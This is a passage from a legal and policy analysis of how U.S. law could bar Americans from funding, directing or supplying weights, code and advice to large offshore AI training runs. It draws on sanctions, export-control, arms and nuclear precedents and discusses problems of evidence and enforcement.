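A ban on assisting foreign runs would need a general permission, like the standing licences OFAC issues, or American companies would stop dealing with foreign AI developers. The permission could allow buying a foreign developer's existing products at ordinary prices, giving legal advice on the ban, keeping accounts for a foreign affiliate, and paying the affiliate's staff who do not work on a covered run.

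Congress should be careful about borrowing from the outbound rule. The Treasury Department's 2024 proposal made exceptions for several kinds of deal, including some purchases of publicly traded shares and transactions within a company. The exception for shares would do little harm in an AI statute, since a pension fund that buys a listed developer's stock from another investor gives the developer no money. But the exception for transactions within a company would defeat the ban, because it would cover the lab's $200 million of credits to its own subsidiary.

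The ban would need a narrower permission for shared computer systems than the one OFAC gave the foreign subsidiaries that traded with Iran. It could cover email and payroll software, but it would have to exclude the code repository and the software that assigns chips to jobs, at least for the engineers on the covered run.

The permission should also cover some safety work, such as testing the finished Dublin model for its ability to help make a biological weapon and reporting the result to the developer and a government. Testing during training is harder to permit, because engineers can use the results to decide what to change. The law might sensibly allow tests and warnings but forbid work on the fixes. Some safety researchers would find that limit absurd, and in an emergency they would be right, so the agency in charge would need the power to waive it within hours.

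### Licences for particular runs

Some offshore runs would be as safe as any run in California, and Congress might want to let Americans help with them. The outbound rule offers a model, since it lets the Treasury exempt investments it finds to be in the national interest. The lab and the foreign developer could apply together for a licence, and the agency could set conditions such as a maximum run size, regular reports, and access for inspectors. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside American AI companies, and a licence could also require them at a developer in Dublin, if Ireland agreed.

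A licence of this kind would give the U.S. government some influence over training runs that it could not regulate directly, because foreign developers that wanted American money or cloud services would have to accept its conditions. Developers that needed neither would ignore the scheme, and if the conditions were too burdensome, more developers would find money and computing elsewhere.

The agency would also have to actually grant licences. OFAC presumes refusal for most Iranian applications, which shows how quickly a licensing system can become a ban. Under the Sanders–Casar bill the problem would be worst at the start, because the pause would begin at once and nobody could get a charter until the new department had staff and rules. During those months labs would have the strongest reason to move work abroad and no lawful way to ask permission to help with foreign runs. A drafter who wanted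 both a pause and a ban on such help would do better to let an existing agency, probably the Commerce Department, license foreign runs from the first day.

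## Supplying weights, code and know-how

The lab in San Francisco could also help its London team by sending files and answering questions. A ban on assisting a large foreign training run would formally cover this, but such help is harder to stop than funding and raises additional legal problems.

### What the lab can send

A regulator who discovers in the third month that a lab is paying for a foreign run with monthly cloud credits can stop the remaining credits, but model weights can be sent all at once. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a fast commercial connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry to London in under 15 minutes. At the rough prices assumed for the Dublin run, training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations costs about $125 million. A team that received the weights could bring the model up to 10^26 operations for another $14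 million. The lab would have handed over most of the value of a large run while keeping its own copy.

The timing of a ban matters more for weights than for investments. The Treasury can force an investor to sell a banned stake, but nobody can reliably take back weights, because it is very hard to check that the recipient has deleted them. If a lab sent its best model to London the day before the law took effect, the transfer would be lawful and the team there could build on the model for years.

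Training code is less valuable than weights. Much of the basic code is public, and a competent team can often reconstruct the rest, but a lab's private software for keeping thousands of chips working together would probably still save the London team months. Code also needs constant updates as chips and models change, so a lab supplying London would have to keep sending them, and each one would be a new violation.

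Some training data is easy to replace because it comes from the public web. The London team would find it harder to replace the examples the lab paid specialists to write, or the lab's records of which data improved earlier models.

Live advice cannot be copied in the same way, and it ends when the adviser stops giving it. But researchers in London who worked on the lab's last model already know some of what an adviser would tell them, such as which experiments failed. A ban on supply cannot cover what a foreign person abroad already knows. The lab could use confidentiality agreements to stop former staff from using its secrets, but it would not enforce them if it wanted the London run to succeed.

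### The control on weights, from 2025 to 2026

The United States has had one general export control on weights, which it never enforced. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added weights to the list of controlled items as entry 4E091. BIS chose to control weights because thieves could copy them and send them anywhere instantly, and because weights are harder to recreate than the code around them.

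The entry covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with U.S. technology. American export law would probably have applied to a model that the London team trained in Norway, even if no American had worked on it.

That would not have stopped the London run, because 4E091 controlled the movement of weights and not the training. Nor would it have stopped the lab from sending weights to London. The rule required a licence for every country, but it made an exception for companies in 18 places, including Britain, Ireland and Norway, if both the company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in those places or the United States. An American lab's English subsidiary met that test. BIS wanted to keep the weights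 away from China and other adversaries, and it expected American developers to store models abroad to serve foreign customers. To stop a lab from training offshore, a control on weights would have to apply to the allied countries that this one exempted.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, though some later accounts treat it as having ended then. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That removal included the entry for weights, according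 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule mainly restricts chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, so it poses little risk to a London team with no Chinese customer.

As of early December 2026, no entry on the control list specifically covers model weights. A lab may send them to London unless it knows they will be put to a forbidden use, such as military intelligence, or the government has told it to get a licence.

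### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government used that last power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June, and *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it did so after reviewing the national security concerns.

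*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. For 18 days the law barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the lab's best work, which is roughly what a ban on supplying an offshore team would have to do. But because Anthropic also cut off its American staff and customers, the episode shows little about how well a foreign team would manage alone.

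The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Under the export regulations, an American company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user who only queries the model never sees its weights or code, so it is a stretch to say the company has released them. The essay accepts that letting an employee work directly with the weights probably is a release. Rozenshtein likewise considers weights the clearest fit for export controls.

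A control on weights would therefore affect a lab's foreign researchers in San Francisco before it affected anyone in London. Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model and, in the long run, make it hard for American labs to hire abroad. It would also conflict with the sanctions definition of a U.S. person, which includes a Canadian engineer on a work visa in California. Under the deemed-export rules, the same engineer is a foreign person, and the lab needs a licence to show them controlled technology. If Congress combined the two approaches carelessly, the engineer would be barred from both advising colleagues in London and reading the lab's own files.

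The order also did not prevent an American from questioning the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. A person-based rule, such as a ban on assistance, could fill that gap because it would apply to the American who forwarded the answers.

### Arms and nuclear rules that restrict the help itself

Two older sets of rules require permission for the help itself, whether or not any controlled item moves. The State Department administers one of them, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). ITAR covers a list of military goods, technical data about them, and "defence services", which section 120.32 defines to include helping or training a foreign person to design, develop, produce, repair or use a listed item. An American who advises a foreign company on a missile's guidance system needs the State Department's approval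 even if the company built the missile itself.

Under section 124.1, the American needs approval even if all the information used is public. A retired engineer who taught the company's staff from published textbooks could still be providing a defence service. Export controls on items, by contrast, don't apply to published technology. The arms rules treat knowing which textbook applies, and how, as valuable in itself. Applied to AI, this approach would cover an American researcher who used only published papers to fix the London team's failing run.

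The arms rules still apply to Americans who take jobs with foreign companies. In September 2021 the Justice Department announced that three former American military and intelligence personnel had agreed to pay more than $1.68 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. They had first worked in the Emirates for an American contractor that had the State Department's approval, then moved to the Emirati company, which had no such approval. Several people had warned them that they were providing a defence service and needed a licence. If three of a lab's American researchers resigned and joined the London team, a clause modelled on the arms rules would also apply to them.

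The arms rules do not treat foreign employees as U.S. persons just because they are in the United States, so a company needs a licence before it may show technical data to an engineer on a work visa. It needs no licence for citizens, permanent residents or refugees with protected status. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of offences that included giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from a military drone project. He was sentenced to four years in prison.

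The nuclear rules are a closer model for AI. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone subject to U.S. jurisdiction to "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in producing special nuclear material (plutonium and certain enriched uranium) abroad without the Energy Secretary's authorisation. The Energy Department's regulations, 10 CFR Part 810, apply this ban to technical help with reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. They also cover technology transfers by foreign subsidiaries, contractors and licensees under an American's direction or control.

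Like the export-control ban on support, Part 810 applies even to work that is lawful at home. American companies operate reactors, but they still need authorisation to help a foreign company build one. Congress could similarly restrict American help with large training runs abroad without restricting training in the United States. That would avoid the problem of having no underlying prohibition, though foreign governments would reasonably ask why a run was dangerous only in their country.

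In 2017 Allen Ho, an American engineer, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the nuclear rules and received a two-year prison sentence. He had recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned power company. Their work included checking computer codes for reactors, so much of the illegal help was expert work on someone else's software.

Part 810 is milder towards allies. It gives a general authorisation for most help to civilian nuclear work in listed countries, including Britain, though the American providing the help usually has to report it within 30 days of starting. Help to other countries needs a specific authorisation, which can take many months. The same list applies to foreign employees in the United States, so an American reactor company may usually share technology with a British engineer but generally needs a specific authorisation to share it with a Chinese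 one. There is an exception for people who work at licensed nuclear plants, have passed the plant's security checks and have signed confidentiality agreements. Part 810 also exempts permanent residents and the transfer of public information, and it is looser than the arms rules on public information.

Neither regime would be easy to copy for AI. Nuclear engineers work at a small number of sites and usually know that their field is regulated, whereas a machine-learning researcher may discuss training methods with foreign friends every week. An AI version of Part 810 would need a high size threshold, and probably an exemption for general conversation, to avoid outlawing most of the field's ordinary activity.

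### The exemption for information

A president would probably consider IEEPA to ban the supply of weights without a new law, but section 1702(b)(3) bars the president from regulating, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. It lists publications, films, compact disks and artworks among its examples, and applies regardless of format or payment.

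The outbound investment rule was originally based on IEEPA, and the Treasury Department's 2024 preamble summarises a commenter's objection that relied on the exemption. The commenter said the rule's real aim was to control access to American expertise and professional networks. They called this the "sharing of information" and argued that IEEPA did not allow the Treasury to ban it unless espionage or export-control law already covered the information. The Treasury replied that it was regulating transactions such as share purchases and joint ventures, and that the rule did not apply without one. Section 850.503 also expressly excludes from the rule anything the exemption protects.

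The reply is convincing for an investment rule, since buying shares in a Chinese chip company does not become an export of information just because the buyer may later give advice. It would not work for a ban on sending weights, because the transfer itself is what the government wants to stop.

Calling the transfer a transaction would not necessarily help the government. In 2020 the Trump administration used IEEPA to forbid various business dealings with the video app TikTok, arguing that it was regulating the dealings, not the videos. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because these would indirectly have stopped Americans from exchanging informational materials. Congress later passed a law against the app's Chinese ownership that did not rely on IEEPA, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

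It is unsettled whether weights count as "information". One argument that they do is that a weights file is a long list of numbers, and the exemption applies regardless of format. The counterargument is that people don't read weights to learn something but load them into a computer to do work, which makes weights more like a machine part than a film. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion Legaltech argued in its lawsuit against the June 2026 order that Anthropic's models were informational materials. But the order was based on the export-control statute, which has no exemption for informational materials, and the government lifted it a week after the company sued.

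### Weights that export controls cover

The exemption does not protect exports that the government controls under the Export Administration Act of 1979 for national security reasons, or for foreign policy reasons connected with weapons proliferation or terrorism. It also does not protect material covered by the espionage laws. Section 560.315 of the Iran regulations repeats these limits.

While 4E091 remained in the regulations, the government could have argued that the weights of the largest closed models fell within this exception. But Congress repealed most of the 1979 act in 2018, so a court would have had to decide whether controls under the newer export statute count. BIS's stated reason for the control would also have mattered. The argument is much harder to make now, because the exception depends on an export control that no longer exists.

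If a future administration put weights back on the list, it could refuse export licences for them. It could also use IEEPA against people who supplied them, but that would mainly add the facilitation clause, which would cover Americans who arranged or financed somebody else's transfer.

Private training code may be easier to regulate than weights. Under OFAC's Iran regulations (section 560.210), the exemption does not cover exports of software subject to the export regulations. Most unpublished American software is subject to them, even when it needs no licence for most countries. A lab might challenge OFAC's reading, because the statute's own exception is narrower.

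### When information becomes a service

Even where the exemption applies, OFAC limits it to material that already exists. Section 560.210 excludes works "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal, as well as substantive alterations or improvements to a work. OFAC regards these as services, which it may ban.

The question became a public dispute over academic editing. In September 2003 OFAC told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that publishes technical journals, that it could publish papers by Iranian authors but could not substantially improve them first. Even reordering paragraphs or correcting grammar might be a forbidden service. The society objected, and in April 2004 OFAC ruled that its normal peer review and copy-editing were lawful. In that process, reviewers sent comments and the author decided what to change.

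Publishers and writers' groups sued a few months later. In December 2004 OFAC issued a general licence that allowed ordinary publishing work with Iranian authors, including co-writing and substantial editing, though not for the Iranian government. The licence solved most of the publishers' practical problems. But by licensing the work instead of treating it as exempt, OFAC kept its view that improving a foreigner's work can be a service.

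Under this distinction, a lab that sent London a finished set of weights would have the strongest case for the exemption, because it would be exporting something that already existed, even though the weights are the most valuable help it could give. If London asked for a version adapted to its own project and the lab trained one, OFAC could call that a service. An engineer who rewrote the London team's code would be altering somebody else's work. A researcher who read the team's training plan and sent back comments might be closer to a peer reviewer, particularly if the team was free to ignore them.

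The exemption would thus let the government stop the small, continuing kinds of help but not the largest one, which is nearly the opposite of what a ban on offshore training needs.

### A statute outside IEEPA

Congress can avoid the exemption by using a different statute, because section 1702(b)(3) limits only the powers that IEEPA grants. The COINS Act, for example, amends the Defense Production Act of 1950, according to Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The 1950 act lets the government direct industry for national defence and has no general exemption for information. Mondaq's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule* reports that the COINS Act exempts "authorized intelligence activities", but the act does not appear to repeat IEEPA's exemption for information.

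For now the difference has no practical effect, because section 850.503 is still in force and the outbound programme concerns only investments. The Treasury could also keep a similar section in the new regulations. The difference would matter if Congress added technology transfers to the programme. The programme might not suit them, because the COINS Act expires after seven years, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). A lab could then send its London team the weights it had withheld until then.

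A separate statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Advice is plainly speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign groups that the government had listed as terrorist, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities. The court stressed that the ban covered only help given in coordination with those groups and left people free to speak independently. A ban on advising an offshore training run could be limited in the same way. But a court might demand better evidence that advising forty researchers in London was dangerous, because they are not a terrorist group.

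A clause on supply might read:

> No U.S. person may give a foreign person unpublished weights, training code or training data, or technical advice, knowing that the recipient will use it in a covered run.

If "knowing" includes having reason to know, as it does in the outbound rule, a lab that sent its newest weights to a training team could not defend itself by claiming it was unsure how they would be used. But labs have ordinary reasons to keep weights abroad, such as serving European customers from European data centres. They could keep doing this if they let local staff run the model without being able to copy the weights. If a lab learned that its London team had begun a covered run with weights it had sent earlier, the earlier transfer would not have broken the clause, but sending any update after that would.

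The clause should treat everyone in the United States as a U.S. person, as the Treasury's rules do. The Canadian engineer in California could then read the lab's files but would be barred from passing them to London. This seems better than deemed exports in both respects. If the engineer moved back to Toronto, the lab would have to cut off their access to unpublished files needed for a covered run, but it could do nothing about what the engineer remembered.

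### Weights that are already public

A ban on private supply can do little about weights that anybody can download. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, technology and software are generally outside export controls once they are published, meaning that the public can get them and pass them on without restriction. The 2025 control followed this principle and left out open-weight models. It also left out closed models that were less powerful than the best open ones, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations, according to a law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The control would therefore have stopped covering a closed model once a more powerful open model was released.

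That was a sensible way to set the limit, because withholding a closed model from London leaves the team worse off only by the gap between that model and the best one it can download. If the public model is nearly as good, the researchers lose a few months at most, but if the lab's unreleased model is far ahead, the ban matters a great deal. The ban's effect would therefore change over time and depend partly on what other companies, including foreign ones, chose to publish.

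A lab could also use the exclusion for published material to get round a ban. If it may not send its weights to London, it could post them on the internet for London to download. Few labs would do this with their best model, because every competitor would get it too. A lab might do it with last year's model, which it was about to replace, if London needed only a good starting point. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the general point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Penalising the lab afterwards would therefore not stop the training run.

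Congress could remove the exclusion for published information for some weights. The export regulations contain a small precedent. Since 2020 they have controlled certain computer files for making guns even after somebody posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a machine. Like those files, weights do something when a computer runs them. But a ban on publishing weights would apply to every American developer of open models, including those with no foreign team, and would be the part of the law most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

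A clause on advice could work even where the weights are public. If it followed the arms rules, an American could not help the London team train an open model past the size limit, even though anyone could lawfully download that model. The clause would then deprive the London researchers only of help they could not find online or work out for themselves.

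## Teams no U.S. person helps, and the problem of proof

Each of the model clauses penalises an American who pays for, directs or supplies a foreign team. They would have no effect on a team that never needed an American, and would have little effect on Americans whose help left no record for investigators to find.

### Independent foreign teams

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early research, and it hired most of its researchers in China. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, no U.S. person would have paid for the run, ordered it or worked on it, so the government would have nobody to charge. The same would be true of a developer in Paris with French staff and French funding.

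Such a team may not need a covered run to build a good model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. That is about 4 × 10^24 operations at the speed assumed for the Dublin run, or 4 per cent of the limit.

The bans would matter more to developers with mixed funding. Mistral, a French developer, has raised money from American venture funds as well as from ASML. Before a covered run, it would have to forgo new American money or show that the money would pay for something else. Losing those investors might delay the run, but it would also leave the U.S. government with fewer people to question about the training.

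A team with no American backers or staff is tied to the United States only by its chips. Most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so U.S. export rules apply to them abroad. Since November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to supply them to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence, even if its owner had no part in the original export.

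The rule applies above a threshold equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A similar licence for data centres that host covered runs could therefore have a far higher threshold and exempt most data centres. The licence would bind a Norwegian company that had never dealt with a U.S. person, which no facilitation clause can do. Norway might well object to an American agency deciding what a French developer may do in a Norwegian building. The rule also would not cover a team whose chips were made without any American technology.

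### When the lab itself moves

A lab could also stop being a U.S. company. Its owners could set up a new parent company in London, move the chief executive and research leaders there, and close the San Francisco offices. The new company would be a foreign person, and so would every foreign employee who left the United States. The bans would then apply only through the lab's remaining American ties.

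Staff are the strongest of these. An American chief executive could not legally order a covered run from London, but a British one who had moved back from California could. Nobody still working in San Francisco, of any nationality, could help with the run.

An American pension fund that bought shares in the lab years ago gives it nothing by keeping them. The fund would break the ban on help only if it put in new money with reason to know that the money would pay for a covered run, or if its representative on the board voted for the run. The Iran rule on foreign subsidiaries might not apply either, because ten American funds holding 8 per cent each would probably not count as one owner unless they acted together.

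The lab could replace an American cloud company with a local provider when the contract ended. The government would have no leverage over the lab through Americans who only bought the finished product. New American investment would probably be the hardest tie to give up, because a lab that trains the largest models has to raise money repeatedly.

Congress could treat a lab that moves abroad as a U.S. person, on terms similar to those in American tax law. If a U.S. company puts itself under a new foreign parent and its former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of that parent, the law taxes the parent as an American company, unless the group does substantial business in the new country. Collecting a penalty would still be difficult once the lab's offices, staff and bank accounts had all left the United States.

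The Treasury has proposed a comparable test for foreign companies in which Americans may not invest. Under the October 2026 proposal, according to Rhodium Group, a company's principal place of business would include the place where it carries out its main activities, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks this is a response to Manus, an AI company that moved from Beijing to Singapore. After the move, the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in the company.

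China had more success with Manus. The company announced its move in July 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it in December. Chinese authorities said Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, Fortune (2026) reports, and in April 2026 they blocked the purchase. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that Chinese regulators give more weight to where a company's technology, staff and data come from than to where its holding company is located. Manus cancelled the deal and resumed independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

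But China could also reach Manus's founders. It called them to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). The U.S. government has no obvious power to keep a research chief in the country because of what they know. China also did not stop the work, since former Manus employees carried on at Meta's offices in Singapore while their founders were in China. A government can block a departed company's sale without stopping its work, but a training ban is meant to stop the work.

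### Researchers who start again

Researchers might leave the United States without the lab. Any who are not American could join a new team in Paris and work on a covered run as soon as they had left.

The lab could do little about it. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Federal trade secret law can apply abroad if the thief is a U.S. citizen or permanent resident, or if part of the theft happened in the United States. But it protects particular secrets, such as an unpublished training method, not a researcher's general skill or judgement.

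Starting again without the lab's weights would be expensive, and the money could not come from Americans. The ban on finance would therefore slow the new team more than any rule about what its members know. A ban on large training runs in the United States might itself persuade some researchers to leave, and there is no good estimate of how many.

### Which records would show help

If the London team does rely on its old colleagues in California, investigators would need records of it.

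| Record | What it could show | Who holds it | Who could demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs for code and chips | A San Francisco engineer working on the run | The lab and the company renting out the chips | U.S. investigators, from American companies; otherwise the host country |
| File-transfer logs | Weights or code leaving the lab | The lab and its cloud provider | The same |
| Computing invoices and credits | Who paid, and how much | The lab, the foreign team, the cloud provider and banks | U.S. investigators, from American companies and many foreign banks |
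| Calendars, messages and meeting notes | Who set the run's targets | The lab and the foreign team | U.S. investigators, from the lab; the host country, from the team |

Invoices are the best evidence because several parties keep copies and the sums are large. Paying in kroner instead of dollars would not hide the payments, because U.S. authorities in a criminal investigation may subpoena a foreign bank that has an account with an American bank. Since 2021 they have been able to ask for records of any account at the foreign bank.

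Logs are less useful. A transfer log may show that a lab sent a terabyte of weights to a European data centre, but labs routinely do this to serve European customers. An access log may show that an account in San Francisco changed the London team's code. If an AI agent was using the account, the log may not show who instructed the agent.

Meeting records would be the best proof of direction, but people don't have to take notes on a call, and messages may no longer exist when an investigation starts. The ten-year record-keeping rule for sanctions would not cover a training ban unless Congress extended it. Congress could also require a lab to record every transfer of unpublished weights abroad and the reason for it, so that investigators could at least compare those records with the invoices.

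The location of the records matters less when an American company controls them. Since 2018 a U.S. statute has required American cloud and communications companies to hand over customer data they control, even if it is stored abroad. A Norwegian company with no American presence has no such duty. Under European privacy law, a foreign subpoena alone does not justify sending personal data abroad, so the Irish company might have a good excuse for withholding its employees' messages.

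### Reports from developers and cloud companies

An executive order imposed such a duty in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The European Union has a lower threshold. A developer of a general-purpose model for the European market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission might therefore know about the Dublin run before any American agency did, but it would have no duty to tell one.

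Cloud companies could report on their customers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits that use allocation logs, bills and usage data to add up each customer's computing. They rate the method as moderately effective and suggest limiting it to large customers in risky places, because it is fairly intrusive. They also propose closer checks on who owns a customer, which would quickly lead from the Dublin company to the Californian lab.

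Each cloud provider sees only its own customers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a developer could divide a run among several providers, and that they would struggle to detect this without sharing information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the same point about customers who spread their use across countries. Rahman adds that advances in training across scattered hardware have made it more feasible to do large runs without one big cluster. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an information-sharing system like the ones banks use against fraud.

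A cloud company can learn who rents its chips and who pays for them, but even its complete reports would not show that someone in San Francisco sets the customer's targets by video call. Customer checks would therefore help most in enforcing the ban on finance, and hardly at all with the bans on direction and advice.

The law is moving towards such checks, though they are aimed at Chinese customers. Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the November rule narrows that position without abandoning it. The rule requires data centres to check their customers for Chinese ownership or control. Checking whether an American lab was behind those customers would take little extra work.

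The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access directly, passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still before Congress in late July.

### Protection for insiders

An engineer or accountant could reveal things that no cloud company would see. An employee in California who reported a breach of a federal training ban would already have some protection, because state law bars employers from punishing workers who report federal violations to the government. SB 53 adds protection for staff who manage the most serious AI risks.

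The people who knew most about an offshore training run would be in London or Dublin. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that a U.S. whistleblower law against retaliation did not protect a Taiwanese compliance officer whom Siemens had employed in China. An AI whistleblower statute would have to expressly cover the foreign staff of American companies, and even then it could not easily help someone whose employer had no American ties.

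British law protects workers who report a breach of a foreign law, but they qualify more easily if they tell their employer or a designated British regulator than if they tell the U.S. Treasury. The London researchers would have no reason to fear prosecution for their own part in the run, which is lawful, but reporting the run could end work they had chosen to do.

### What the Treasury's notifications suggest

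The outbound investment programme gives a rough idea of how much a government learns from mandatory reporting. The Treasury Department received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, from venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individual investors. Nobody has published how many deals should have been reported, so the Treasury may have heard about nearly all of them or only a small share. It also looks for unreported deals itself, which is how it caught Amidi.

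The count leaves out banned deals, because people don't notify the government of deals they are not allowed to make. It also leaves out most deals that Americans direct at foreign companies, because the COINS Act's extension of the direction rule to notifiable deals has not yet taken effect. Rhodium Group writes that the October proposal would require American executives at foreign companies to notify the Treasury personally, which would give the Treasury its first figures on how often Americans direct such deals.

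An agency enforcing a ban on offshore help should expect to see less than the Treasury does, particularly of advice, which nobody announces.

### Liability for hidden help

Congress could respond to hidden help by copying OFAC's strict liability. A lab could then no longer defend itself by claiming it thought its credits were paying for customer service, but the change would not help investigators find the credits.

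The burden would fall mostly on people who had done nothing dishonest, such as an American contractor whose networking software a French developer later used in a covered run. Many contractors, banks and cloud companies would turn foreign developers away, and foreign companies would have another reason not to hire Americans.

A knowledge standard protects the contractor, but a careful wrongdoer can exploit it. If the French developer signs a statement that its run will stay below the limit, the American has a defence unless there was reason to doubt the statement. Export-control guidance partly addresses this by requiring exporters to investigate warning signs and forbidding what Avellar and Grunewald call "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. Proving that somebody ignored a warning sign still takes emails or witnesses,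 and those may be abroad.

The two standards could apply to different people. A lab can find out what its own subsidiary is training, so it could reasonably be liable, without proof of knowledge, for money, weights or computing it gives an affiliate. The same rule could cover a team for a few years after the lab sells it or spins it off. Strangers would be liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, about the training. The strict rule would then apply where hidden help is most likely, though a lab might respond by not owning foreign research teams.

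### What the host country could add

Investigators could get much further with help from the country where the team works. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes the investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export-control violations and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company together and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. American agents could have got Nvidia's records alone, but they needed Singapore's consent to inspect the site.

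The two governments were enforcing different laws. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police were investigating whether anyone had made false declarations about server purchases, which is an offence under Singapore's own law.

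In November 2026 they said they had too little evidence of such offences by Huang, but they warned her for giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Singapore had also asked for information about Supermicro, an American server maker, and received little help (Koh, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, 2026). So even two governments that wanted to cooperate had trouble getting evidence from each other. They are now setting up a mechanism to help enforce the American chip controls (The Star, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). The United States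 has also applied pressure through its November rule, which added Singapore to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips and threatened import restrictions, among other measures, against countries that tolerate evasion.

A host country would find it harder to help with a case about training assistance than with one about chips. Inspectors can count chips, though smugglers have allegedly used dummy servers to fool them. Inspectors at the Norwegian data centre could see that the chips were busy, but not who had chosen the training data. To find that out, Irish or British police would have to seize messages from a local company whose work was legal there, and a court might ask what offence they were investigating.

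Extradition treaties raise the same difficulty because they normally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Britain would probably refuse to extradite an American in London who had directed a covered run there, unless British law also made that a crime. Some governments might obstruct an American case. The European Union, for example, forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran and Cuba.

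A host country could help most by passing its own version of the underlying prohibition. If Britain required a licence for large training runs, the London team would need one even if no American had helped it, and British officials could demand its records directly. Britain would have less reason to do this while the United States had no such rule, and it might not want to lose the investment that a relocating lab would bring.
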